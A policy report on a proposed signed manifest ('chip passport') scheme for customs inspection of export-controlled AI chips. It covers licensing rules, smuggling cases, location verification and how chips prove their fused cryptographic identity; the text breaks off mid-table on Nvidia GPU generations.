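# Signed chip manifests ("chip passports") for customs inspection of AI hardware

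## How controlled AI chips cross borders and what is checked now

A controlled AI chip here means a data-centre AI processor, or a computer containing one, that needs an export licence or permit for some destinations. A signed chip manifest, or chip passport, is a digitally signed list of the controlled AI chips in one consignment (the goods that travel under one set of transport and customs papers). Each entry describes one chip and ties it to a secret key or number that the manufacturer set permanently inside that chip. A customs officer could use the manifest to check whether the boxes hold the listed chips, and could tell if anyone had altered the list.

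As of December 2026, no government appears to run a signed manifest scheme for AI chips, and nobody has published a complete design for one, although several of the parts exist. The purpose would be to make diversion harder, meaning the movement of controlled goods to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. US prosecutors have brought several diversion cases over AI chips bound for China. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises one in which a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, some falsely branded and declared as "adapters". How much a manifest would add depends on what officials can already check.

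### Which chips and servers need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on dual-use goods, issued its first rules on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). US rules give each type of listed product a classification number. Chips above certain performance limits fall under 3A090, and computers, assemblies and components that contain them fall under 4A090.

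Malaysia has since adopted nearly the same limits under the codes 3U090 and 4U090. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* notes that the range of chips under 3U090 mirrors the American one. The definitions appear in full in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry. They rest on two quantities:

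- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions.
- Performance density = TPP ÷ the area in square millimetres of the logic dies made with a modern (non-planar) transistor process.

| Part of the definition | TPP | Performance density |
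|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Data sheets usually count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is the listed speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, exactly at the top limit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has an advertised peak of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. An officer cannot determine a chip's TPP by looking at it. The figure comes from the maker's data sheet, and in practice the officer relies on the maker's own classification.

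The same processor can cross a border in several forms. The smallest common form is a module, a small card holding the packaged chip and its memory. Eight modules go on a baseboard, which a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro installs in a steel chassis with ordinary processors, fans and power supplies. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation weighs around 130 kilograms. Newer systems also ship as whole racks, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which holds 72 AI chips and weighs over a tonne. Other chips travel on plug-in boards for standard slots. One line on an invoice can therefore cover one chip or 72, most of them hidden under heat sinks and bolted metal. Because servers also contain encryption functions, their papers may show an encryption code such as 5A002.z or 5A992.z instead of a classification starting with 3A or 4A. The final "z" marks a product that also meets the control limits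 for AI chips.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its destination and buyer, and the rules have changed often. In January 2026 BIS began to review licence applications for some older chips bound for China case by case. One condition in the Federal Register is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers their risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter files certain reports. BIS warns that its posted instructions for those reports may change.

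Two identical servers can thus land in Kuala Lumpur on the same flight, one needing a licence and the other not. The same rule also covers how buyers use the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to ship chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. No border inspection could establish how much computing power a data centre will supply to these companies, but a reliable count of the chips at each site would help whoever has to work it out.

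### One shipment and its papers

Suppose a server builder in California sells 20 servers, each with eight chips, to a data-centre operator in Malaysia and sends them by air. The builder first applies to BIS for a licence, naming the product, its classification, the quantity, the value and the end user. The buyer signs a statement of how it will use the servers. When the goods are ready, the builder writes a commercial invoice (seller, buyer, goods, price) and a packing list (what is in each box, with weights). A freight forwarder, which arranges the transport, books the flight. The air waybill, the airline's contract of carriage, lists the sender, the consignee, the number of pieces, the weight and a short description.

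Each shipment also needs a tariff code. Under the Harmonized System, which customs services use worldwide, complete computers fall in heading 8471, computer parts in 8473 and integrated circuits in 8542. These headings do not distinguish AI servers from office servers, so the code alone will not draw an officer's attention to a shipment.

Before a shipment departs, the exporter or its forwarder files data about it, called the Electronic Export Information, in a US government database called the Automated Export System. The system returns an Internal Transaction Number as proof of filing. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can see these filings. The government does not publish them, so a Malaysian officer who finds the transaction number on a waybill cannot look up what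 the exporter declared without American help.

None of the standard shipping documents has to identify individual chips, and without a record of which chips should be present, an inspector cannot confirm that the right ones are. The 2025 text of the US Foreign Trade Regulations, which set the contents of the export filing, required the parties, classification, quantity, value and licence number. It also required an identification number for used vehicles but had no corresponding field for processors. Many sellers put server serial numbers on the packing list for warranty and stock-keeping, but this is only commercial habit, and a server's number does not identify the eight chips inside it. BIS can add conditions to individual licences, and it requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports from Data Center Validated End Users, a special class of pre-approved buyers. For everyone else, Avellar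 and Grunewald describe BIS's existing records as quantities and end users accumulated over past shipments, and they point out that the general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs.

Avellar and Grunewald propose taking a random sample of chips and comparing the records for each one across licence, filing, invoice, waybill, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts. They rate this method's effectiveness as low and expect it to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, because forgers can produce every one of these documents. BIS already has the authority to make such comparisons, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

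Many shipments also never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips, and builders in several countries assemble them into servers. US law can still apply, because BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. But a shipment from one Asian country to another generates no US export filing, and a customs officer along the way has only local declarations and whatever papers the shipper supplies.

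### Transit, transshipment and free zones

Customs services call it transit when goods pass through a country on the same aircraft, ship or vehicle, and transshipment when the goods change to another on the way. US rules also cover re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single country. Each may need its own licence. Traders can store, repack or sell goods without paying import duty in a free zone, an area often beside a port or airport. Formalities there are lighter, which helps both legitimate traders and smugglers. In October 2026 Malaysian customs found 30 AI servers declared as electric components in the free zone of the country's main airport, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

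Malaysia has regulated such traffic since 14 July 2025. The ministry's announcement, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), says that all exports, transshipments and transits of such chips need a Strategic Trade Permit. The Directive behind the announcement is narrower in one respect. It requires anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will serve a "restricted activity" to notify the ministry 30 days ahead. Restricted activities are work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and dealings with people engaged in it. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that on a plain reading a shipper with no such knowledge or suspicion does not have to give notice. It adds that the Directive, unlike the announcement, is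 not limited to chips of US origin.

The practical instructions are closer to the broad version. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells shippers to complete an assessment form if their product meets the technical limits, or if they cannot tell whether it does. It expressly includes free zones. The ministry then decides whether the shipment needs a permit, and the permit application must include the manufacturer's classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin. A shipper could still argue from the Directive's wording, but it is unclear whether a Malaysian court would accept the argument.

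The assessment form has fields for chip model, manufacturer, country of origin, quantity, end user, ports, carrier and air waybill number, but not for serial numbers. An officer who later opens the boxes can check the model and count against the form, but cannot tell whether these are the units the ministry assessed.

Companies that knowingly break the rule face fines of up to 20 million ringgit, and individuals who do so face fines of up to 10 million ringgit, up to ten years in prison, or both. Officials valued the 30 servers at 50 million ringgit, more than twice the maximum corporate fine.

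The rule also covers only chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It does not apply when companies import chips for domestic use, the analyst Oh Ei Sun told the news agency Bernama. This is probably one reason the country knows so little about who holds them. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking Washington for the names of importers because his officials lacked proper records of chip customers. If officials don't know which chips entered the country, they will struggle to notice when some leave.

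Singapore and Taiwan, also on these routes, rely on more general laws. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers export, transit and transshipment of goods on its own control list. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires permission for specified high-tech goods bound for restricted areas to pass through ports, bonded warehouses or free-trade zones. Whether either law covers a given server depends on the local list, not the American classification. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) describes the three governments' joint efforts in November 2026.

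### What an officer can do today

Most cargo leaves an airport without anyone opening it. Customs services choose which consignments to inspect by risk scoring, in which software or an analyst compares the declared data with known smuggling patterns. The Malaysian guideline lists warning signs for shippers that would be equally useful to customs officers, including large orders from new or unknown companies, shell companies as buyers, and goods sent to a free zone with no clear onward destination. US cases provide other warning signs. One California exporter was founded 20 days after the licence requirement for its chips was introduced, and it named freight forwarders as the final recipients. However, risk scoring relies on what shippers declare. Customs valued each of the 30 seized servers at about $400,000, which would look odd for electric components, but only if the shipper declared the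 true value.

An X-ray image can show that a box declared as cable adapters contains heavy equipment with circuit boards and large heat sinks. It is much less useful for distinguishing one generation of AI chip from another, or a working server from a convincing shell. The officer has to open the box to check those, and usually finds a closed chassis with a label. The officer can compare the model name and serial number printed on the label with the packing list, or read them to the manufacturer by phone.

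Labels are easy to copy with a printer or move with a heat gun. In the 2026 Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to deceive inspectors at a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for signs of tampering and to test whether the equipment works. That is reasonable advice for a data centre, which has power and cooling, but in a cargo shed inspectors would have to unpack a 130-kilogram machine and find a suitable power supply.

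Customs and Border Protection officers physically inspect shipments at US ports. BIS writes the rules, issues the licences, investigates, and checks on some buyers abroad after delivery. BIS has modest resources. Congress raised its budget by 23 percent for fiscal year 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement, and the administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give the agency enough resources for its task, and they also mention its outdated technology. By comparison, the one network in the "adapters" case allegedly handled chips worth more than a third of the requested annual budget. Any new check that needs many more federal inspectors is therefore unlikely to happen soon.

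US authorities have hidden location trackers in a few shipments. Reuters revealed the practice on 13 August 2025, in a report that Maritime Professional reprinted as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge said that the trackers went only into selected shipments under investigation, and five others in the server trade knew of them in deliveries from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the outer boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Agents sometimes install the devices with administrative approval and sometimes with a judge's warrant. A warrant makes the data easier to use in a criminal trial. The report cites a 1985 case in which customs agents put a tracker in a crate from Hughes Aircraft, but using trackers for chips is newer, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*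 (2025).

Trackers can show where a box went, which no customs paper can. But smugglers know about them. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely searched diverted servers for trackers, and a US court filing quotes a message to one defendant: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it". Because a tracker is separate from the chips, someone can remove it, and it then reports only its own position. Trackers are also better suited to investigations already under way than to routine control of every consignment.

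### Keys, hashes, signatures and certificates

A signed manifest would rest on four standard tools of cryptography.

A computer generates a public key and a secret key together as a pair. The owner keeps the secret key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. In elliptic-curve systems, which are common in small devices, the secret key is a large whole number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on a curve. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second. With well-chosen curves, no publicly known method lets today's computers work back from *Q* to *d* in any useful time, although a sufficiently large quantum computer could.

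A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function always gives 256 bits, whether the file lists one chip or ten thousand. Changing a single digit in the file changes about half of those bits, in a pattern that nobody can predict without running the function. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the whole file.

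A **digital signature** is a short number that travels with the manifest file. To produce it, the signer's computer calculates the file's hash and combines it with the secret key. The officer's device calculates the hash again and enters it, the signature and the signer's public key into a formula that returns valid or invalid. A valid result means that someone who held the secret key signed exactly this file. It does not mean that the file describes the shipment correctly, because a dishonest exporter can sign a false list, and anyone can copy an honest list with its signature and send it with different boxes.

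A **certificate** is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device. The officer needs one to tell the manufacturer's key from the key of a smuggler who uses the manufacturer's name. The officer must also trust the key that signed the certificate, which may have a certificate of its own, and so on up a chain that ends at a root key. The officer's device must already hold the public half of the root key, much as a web browser comes with a built-in list of trusted keys. A thief who obtained the secret half of a chip maker's root key could issue valid certificates for chips that do not exist.

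## The proposal and where it comes from

A customs scheme for AI chips could use these tools in five steps:

1. The chip maker records an identity for each chip during manufacture and issues a certificate for the chip's public key, called a device certificate.
2. The shipper lists every controlled chip in the consignment, with one chip record for each.
3. An accountable party signs the list. This should be someone a government can fine or prosecute if the list is false.
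4. A customs officer checks the signature.
5. The officer tests some of the hardware against the list.

The first four steps produce and check data. Since an accurate list can accompany the wrong boxes, the scheme is worth little without the fifth step, which is also the hardest. The best test is challenge and response, in which the chip, which must be powered on, signs a fresh random number to prove that it holds its secret key.

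Some AI chips already contain such a key. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give Nvidia's H100 as an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a capable state with physical access to the hardware.

No customs service appears to have announced even a trial of such a scheme, and "chip passport" is not an established name. *CHIP* (2025) describes a "passport" for proving who owns a neural network, which is software. The nearest official work is broader. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) presents the US standards institute's workshops on where chips come from, along with a traceability project of the industry association SEMI. Nothing on their agenda concerns customs or export licences. The five-step scheme therefore combines ideas that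 several authors proposed for other purposes.

### Registries of chips and owners

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of chip owners so that governments could check whether anyone had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would examine a random sample of each company's chips, and they could not draw a fair sample without knowing which chips the company owns.

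The count would begin at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. Companies would then have to move the silicon wafers, and later the chips cut from them, securely and verifiably. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. The directory would link each chip's unique ID to its final owner, and someone would have to update the entry if the chip was resold or damaged. Shavit does not describe a document that travels with the goods or a check by customs officers.

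*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applied the idea to export controls. They pointed out that BIS could not reliably know where exported chips were supposed to be. Under their plan, exporters would report chips to a BIS registry, and BIS would pick some at random every two weeks. The owners would mail those chips to a US commercial office, where staff would use a camera to check for tampering and a plug-in scanner to read the ID.

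They calculated the number of inspections as

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*),

where *S* is the number of controlled chips abroad, *N* is the number of smuggled chips worth detecting, and *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one of them. For a million chips, of which smugglers have taken 10,000, a 90 percent chance requires 229 inspections. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 a year. The method is meant for smuggling on a large scale and works much less well for a single shipment. If smugglers diverted only one consignment of 240 chips, the same 460 inspections would have about a 10 percent chance of picking any of them in a year.

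Fist and Grunewald deliberately left the border out of their proposal. One of their criteria was to favour measures at the point of sale, where a few companies dominate, over measures against shipping into China from third countries. That seems a sensible priority for a small agency. They estimated that the full programme would cost about $11 million a year. With this approach, however, BIS would discover a diversion only after the chips had gone.

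A registry also has to deal with chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in under a year, but they note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. A second-hand server could therefore arrive at a border without a reliable record of its history.

### Licences, customs checks and signed files

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes putting more of this information in the export licence. Sellers would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, their recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a strong compliance record might be exempt, provided they reported every resale or relocation to the authorities.

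For enforcement, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely mainly on visits to data centres, where officers would compare the chips they find with the declared inventory. Tamper-evident cameras would help. In their example, a facility in Singapore acquires chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them to China. More visits would reveal that the chips had left, but the proposal does not cover what an officer at the airport could have checked as the chips were leaving.

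*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for giving governments the means to halt dangerous AI training worldwide. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, and a central registry would log its owner, transfers, location and declared use. National customs agencies would inspect chip shipments, check them against the registry, and seize undeclared or blacklisted hardware. This is the closest published idea to a signed manifest, but it is described in a single sentence, with no procedure for reading an identifier inside a closed server.

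It also assumes that customs can consult the registry, although a foreign officer might have no more access to it than to American export filings. A signed file partly avoids this problem because the officer can check it offline on a device that already holds the right root key, but the device would need regular updates about revoked keys.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes what a signed file for one chip could look like. It proposes making AI chips stop working unless a regulator has approved their use. The regulator would issue a small licence file containing the chip's device ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

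Before accepting the file, the chip would check that the device ID is its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable, and the signature matches the regulator's public key. When the allowance ran out, the chip would halt until it received a new licence. Petrie also suggests that several regulators could sign each licence, so that a thief would need more than one secret key to forge one.

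A chip record could borrow much of this format, but it would be checked differently. In Petrie's design, the chip checks the file, and no officer needs to see either the chip or the file. The licence permits computing and does not restrict where the chip may travel. A smuggler could carry an unlicensed chip through any airport, and the design would take effect only when someone switched the chip on. If it worked reliably, it might deter smuggling more than any border check, since the buyer would have paid for a chip that soon stopped working. Petrie acknowledges that a version delivered through firmware, the built-in software that starts the chip, would remain vulnerable to physical attacks on the hardware.

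The idea for the last step comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who propose tracing chips through shipping documents and having inspectors at data centres compare printed serial numbers with the records for a random sample of chips. They acknowledge in a footnote that someone could forge the numbers. Their stronger version uses serial numbers for screening and then has a powered chip prove its identity cryptographically. A customs officer could likewise check many labels quickly and then test a few chips cryptographically. Moving the test from a data centre to a cargo shed is new, and Avellar and Grunewald do not discuss how to do it.

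### Locating chips by signal delay

Much recent work on chip smuggling aims to find out where chips are after delivery. The main method is delay-based location verification, in which a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends the chip a challenge over the internet and measures how long the signed response takes to arrive.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the landmark and the chip. If a landmark in Jakarta receives a correct reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. It cannot be in Kuala Lumpur, nearly 1,200 kilometres away, because a reply over fibre from there would take about 12 milliseconds. A slow reply is much less informative, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

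Honest replies vary in speed, so the operator of the landmark has to accept some slow ones. A smuggler can exploit this by placing a relay near the landmark and forwarding the messages over a fast cable to a chip in another country. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, estimate the distance a smuggler can hide as

*d* = *v*(*T* − *T*<sub>min</sub>) ÷ 2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal in fibre, *T* is the slowest reply the landmark accepts and *T*<sub>min</sub> is the fastest honest reply. In their simulations of an ordinary 5G mobile connection, the difference between the two times was 39.28 milliseconds, enough to hide almost 4,000 kilometres of cable. They propose building a radio into the chip's package and using a special low-delay 5G service, which cut the difference to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. They simulated one device on an otherwise idle cell, so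 a busy data centre might do worse.

Despite this weakness, the method has strong supporters. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains how he and two colleagues compared five kinds of location check. They judged only physical inspection and delay-based verification to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Satellite positioning fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay method. But the comparison covered ways to locate chips after export, so it does not show whether border checks are worth their cost.

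The delay method looks cheap, although estimates differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald cite the same research for a higher total of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Even the higher total is small compared with the profits of the large chip makers. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing such a system, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location verification.

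None of this works on a chip in a box, which has no power or network connection. The design by Rajaraman and colleagues has the same limitation despite its built-in radio, because it needs a powered chip and a private 5G cell at each approved data centre. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the delay method could not detect a diversion in transit.

That conclusion is slightly too strong. If a regulator expects 240 chips to start replying from an Indonesian data centre by a certain date and none do, it will know something is wrong. But the cause could be innocent, such as a construction delay or a missing power connection, and a smuggler can use the weeks of doubt to move the chips somewhere that never connects them to a landmark. An officer who finds a mismatch at an airport can still hold the goods.

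This timing is the main argument for a check at the border. A border check also simplifies the technical task in one respect, because the officer already knows where the chips are and only needs to identify them. Rajaraman and colleagues' objection that identification schemes do not reveal where chips are therefore hardly matters there.

### An example: 240 chips from Taiwan to Indonesia

In a hypothetical example, a server builder in Taiwan sells 30 servers, each with eight controlled AI chips (240 in total), to a data-centre operator in Indonesia. BIS has licensed the sale for that operator and its data centre. The servers fly from Taiwan to Kuala Lumpur, wait in a cargo area, and continue to Indonesia on another aircraft, so their stop in Malaysia counts as transshipment.

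At 130 kilograms each, the 30 servers would weigh nearly four tonnes before packaging. They would be worth $12 million at $400,000 each, the value Malaysian customs gave for similar machines. The invoice might have a single line, but the signed manifest would have 240 chip records, grouped by server so that an officer who opens one box knows which eight chip identities to expect.

The example's numbers and route resemble those of a real case. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers that were also travelling from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that the authorities suspected a smuggling syndicate. Those servers travelled under a false description, whereas in the invented case the papers correctly describe the goods as AI servers, and the seller, the buyer and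 the licence are genuine.

The officer in Kuala Lumpur has to find out whether the boxes still hold the 240 chips that left the factory. Someone could have replaced the servers with dummy servers, non-working replicas with copied labels, before the flight from Taiwan. A thief could remove the chips during the stop in Malaysia and send the empty machines on to Indonesia, and only a check on departure from Malaysia or arrival in Indonesia would catch the theft. The Indonesian buyer could also receive every chip and resell them a month later. No import check could prevent that, but delay-based verification might reveal it once the chips stopped replying from the licensed site.

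## The identity fused into a chip

In the example, the officer in Kuala Lumpur has 30 closed servers and a list of 240 chip identities. At least three things can count as a chip's identity: a number on a label, a number that software reports, and a secret key inside the silicon, which is the only one of the three that is hard to copy.

### Printed numbers, electronic numbers and secret keys

The printed serial number is the easiest identifier to read. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work), it is on a sticker on the card, with a bar code for scanners (Nvidia, 2023). In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two people using a hair dryer to move such stickers onto the boxes of dummy servers (Fortune, 2026).

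Software reads the electronic serial number from a running machine. Nvidia's management tool, nvidia-smi, displays several identifiers. The tool's documentation defines the serial number as the one printed on the board, and the UUID as an identifier that appears on no label. A third identifier, the Per Device Identifier (PDI), is a 64-bit number unique to each GPU. Some servers from Dell, HPE and Lenovo also report GPU serial numbers through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance.

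If the electronic number differs from the printed one, somebody may have moved a sticker. The officer learns less from a match, because whoever controls the server can alter the software to display any number. Nvidia's description of the serial number and UUID as immutable applies to a genuine GPU with unaltered software. People have already faked GPUs on io.net, a network that pools computing power from many owners. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that they used virtualised GPUs, among other tricks, to inflate the network's apparent hardware in the hope of earning its tokens.

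An officer never reads a fused secret key, but tests it by challenge and response.

| Identity | Where it is | How an officer checks it | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Sticker on the board or chassis | By eye or with a scanner | Print a copy or move the sticker |
| Electronic serial number, UUID or PDI | Memory on the board or inside the chip | Through software on a running server | Make the software report another number |
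| Fused secret key | Fuses inside the chip | By testing a signature from the chip | Extract the key from the silicon, or steal a copy at the factory |

Although the PDI is inside the chip, it is not secret, so a fake device could report the PDI of a real GPU. The PDI is useful for looking up a chip's record, but the chip needs a key to prove that the record is its own.

### How the maker installs the key

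An electronic fuse is a tiny conductor that a strong pulse of current permanently changes, usually by breaking it. An intact fuse can stand for 0 and a blown one for 1, so a few hundred fuses can hold a secret key. No software can restore a blown fuse. Someone might still corrupt the key by blowing more fuses, so designers usually add a lock that blocks further writing.

Some chips generate their own key pair from electrical noise and send out only the public key. For others, factory equipment generates the pair and writes the secret key into the chip, a process called key injection. On-chip generation is safer because the secret key never has to exist outside the chip.

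Nvidia's H100 has a key pair for 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures. The company's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) says that Nvidia burns the private key into the fuses, keeps the public key, and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacture. This wording suggests that copies exist briefly, in which case anyone who relies on the key must trust the factory to have destroyed them. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* makes the stronger claim, for the switch equipment in the later GB200 systems, that only the component itself can access its private key.

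Nvidia then issues a device certificate for the public key, which chains up to Nvidia's root key. A checker can get the device certificate from the GPU or use the PDI to request it from an Nvidia online service. A shipper that had recorded the PDIs could therefore collect the certificates for a manifest without switching the servers back on.

### The test in symbols

The H100 signs its reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than directly with the fused identity key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, describes how the GPU derives this pair from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, linking the two.

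The GPU derives the attestation key again at every full reset. The key stays the same as long as the measured firmware does, but a firmware update can change it. A chip record should therefore contain the public identity key, which does not change. If it contained the attestation key instead, a routine firmware update in Taiwan after the manifest was signed could make a genuine chip fail inspection in Kuala Lumpur.

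Let *k* be the chip's secret attestation key, *K* the matching public key, *D* the public identity key and *m* the measurements. The symbol ‖ means that one piece of data follows another. The exchange has four steps:

1. The officer's device generates a fresh random number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. Nertney specifies at least 128 bits.
2. The chip computes *s* = Sign<sub>*k*</sub>(*n* ‖ *m*).
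3. The chip returns *m*, *s* and the certificates for *K* and *D*.
4. The officer's device checks that Verify<sub>*K*</sub>(*n* ‖ *m*, *s*) = valid. It then checks that the identity key signed the certificate for *K*, that the maker's chain leads from *D* to a root key already on the device, and that *D* belongs to a chip in the manifest.

Suppose a smuggler recorded a genuine chip's answer to another number, *n*′, before selling the chip. The recorded signature is valid for *n*′ ‖ *m* and fails the check for *n* ‖ *m*. Even if the smuggler recorded answers to a million numbers, the chance that a new 128-bit number matches one of those numbers is 10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup>. To answer the new number, the smuggler needs *k* or access to a chip that holds it.

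This protection depends on who chooses *n*. In Nvidia's usual procedure, a software kit generates it, collects the signed report and sends both to the company's remote attestation service. The service stores each number for 24 hours and rejects a repeat from the same device. That suits a cloud customer who runs the kit in a protected part of the server. For a customs inspection, the number must come from the officer's own device, because software that came with a suspect server could reuse a number for which it already has a signed report.

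The measurements need more cautious treatment than the signature. A standard H100 report contains 64 of them, which the checker compares with reference values from Nvidia. A mismatch can have an innocent cause. An Nvidia advisory describes a repair in which the GPU permanently switches off faulty memory channels by blowing fuses. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and older drivers report an attestation failure. Under the specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, a checker first establishes that the device is authentic and then evaluates its configuration. For customs, authenticity matters most. If the signature is valid but a measurement doesn't match its reference value, the officer should ask about the chip's history before treating the goods as fake.

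### SPDM, a common language for the test

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines common messages for this exchange. Without them, an officer could need different software for each maker's products. The checker sends GET_CERTIFICATE to obtain a device's certificate chain, CHALLENGE with a random number to test the key, and GET_MEASUREMENTS to obtain signed measurements. SPDM can also set up an encrypted connection. In Nvidia's system, the driver on the main processor opens an SPDM session with a small control processor inside the GPU.

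Nvidia has also put SPDM into other components. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network chips, the BlueField-3 data processor and the NVLink6 switch chip. The ConnectX-9 has the same division between permanent and temporary keys as the H100. Nvidia writes one certificate into protected memory during manufacture, and the device generates others each time it starts.

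The standard doesn't specify which makers to trust, so customs services would still have to agree on a list of root keys. It also allows several ways to connect to the device, some much more convenient than others. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how the management controller on BlueField products can request certificates and signed measurements through Redfish, a common web interface for server maintenance. An officer could therefore connect a laptop to the controller without starting the server's operating system.

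The documented route for GPUs is harder. Nvidia appears to support GPU attestation only on systems set up for confidential computing, a mode that encrypts data while the processor works on it. Nertney says this requires a main processor with particular security features from AMD, Intel or Arm. Someone then has to start an encrypted virtual machine and load Nvidia's driver. This may be routine for a data-centre operator, but it would be slow for 30 servers in a cargo shed. Customs would benefit from an identity test that did not need the rest of the confidential-computing setup. The chip already has the key for such a test, so adding one may mainly require a firmware change.

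An officer also has to know which component produced a signature. Some Nvidia boards carry a separate security chip, which the company calls an external root of trust. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), these chips have their own Nvidia certificates and return them over SPDM. A valid signature from one proves that the security chip is present, but somebody could still have removed the GPU beside it.

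### What each generation of Nvidia GPU carries

Nertney traces Nvidia's security features over four generations, and later documents cover Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

| Generation and example | Main security addition | Identity test |
|---|---|---|
| Volta, V100 | Check that firmware is authentic | None documented |
| Turing, T4 | Encrypted firmware | None documented |
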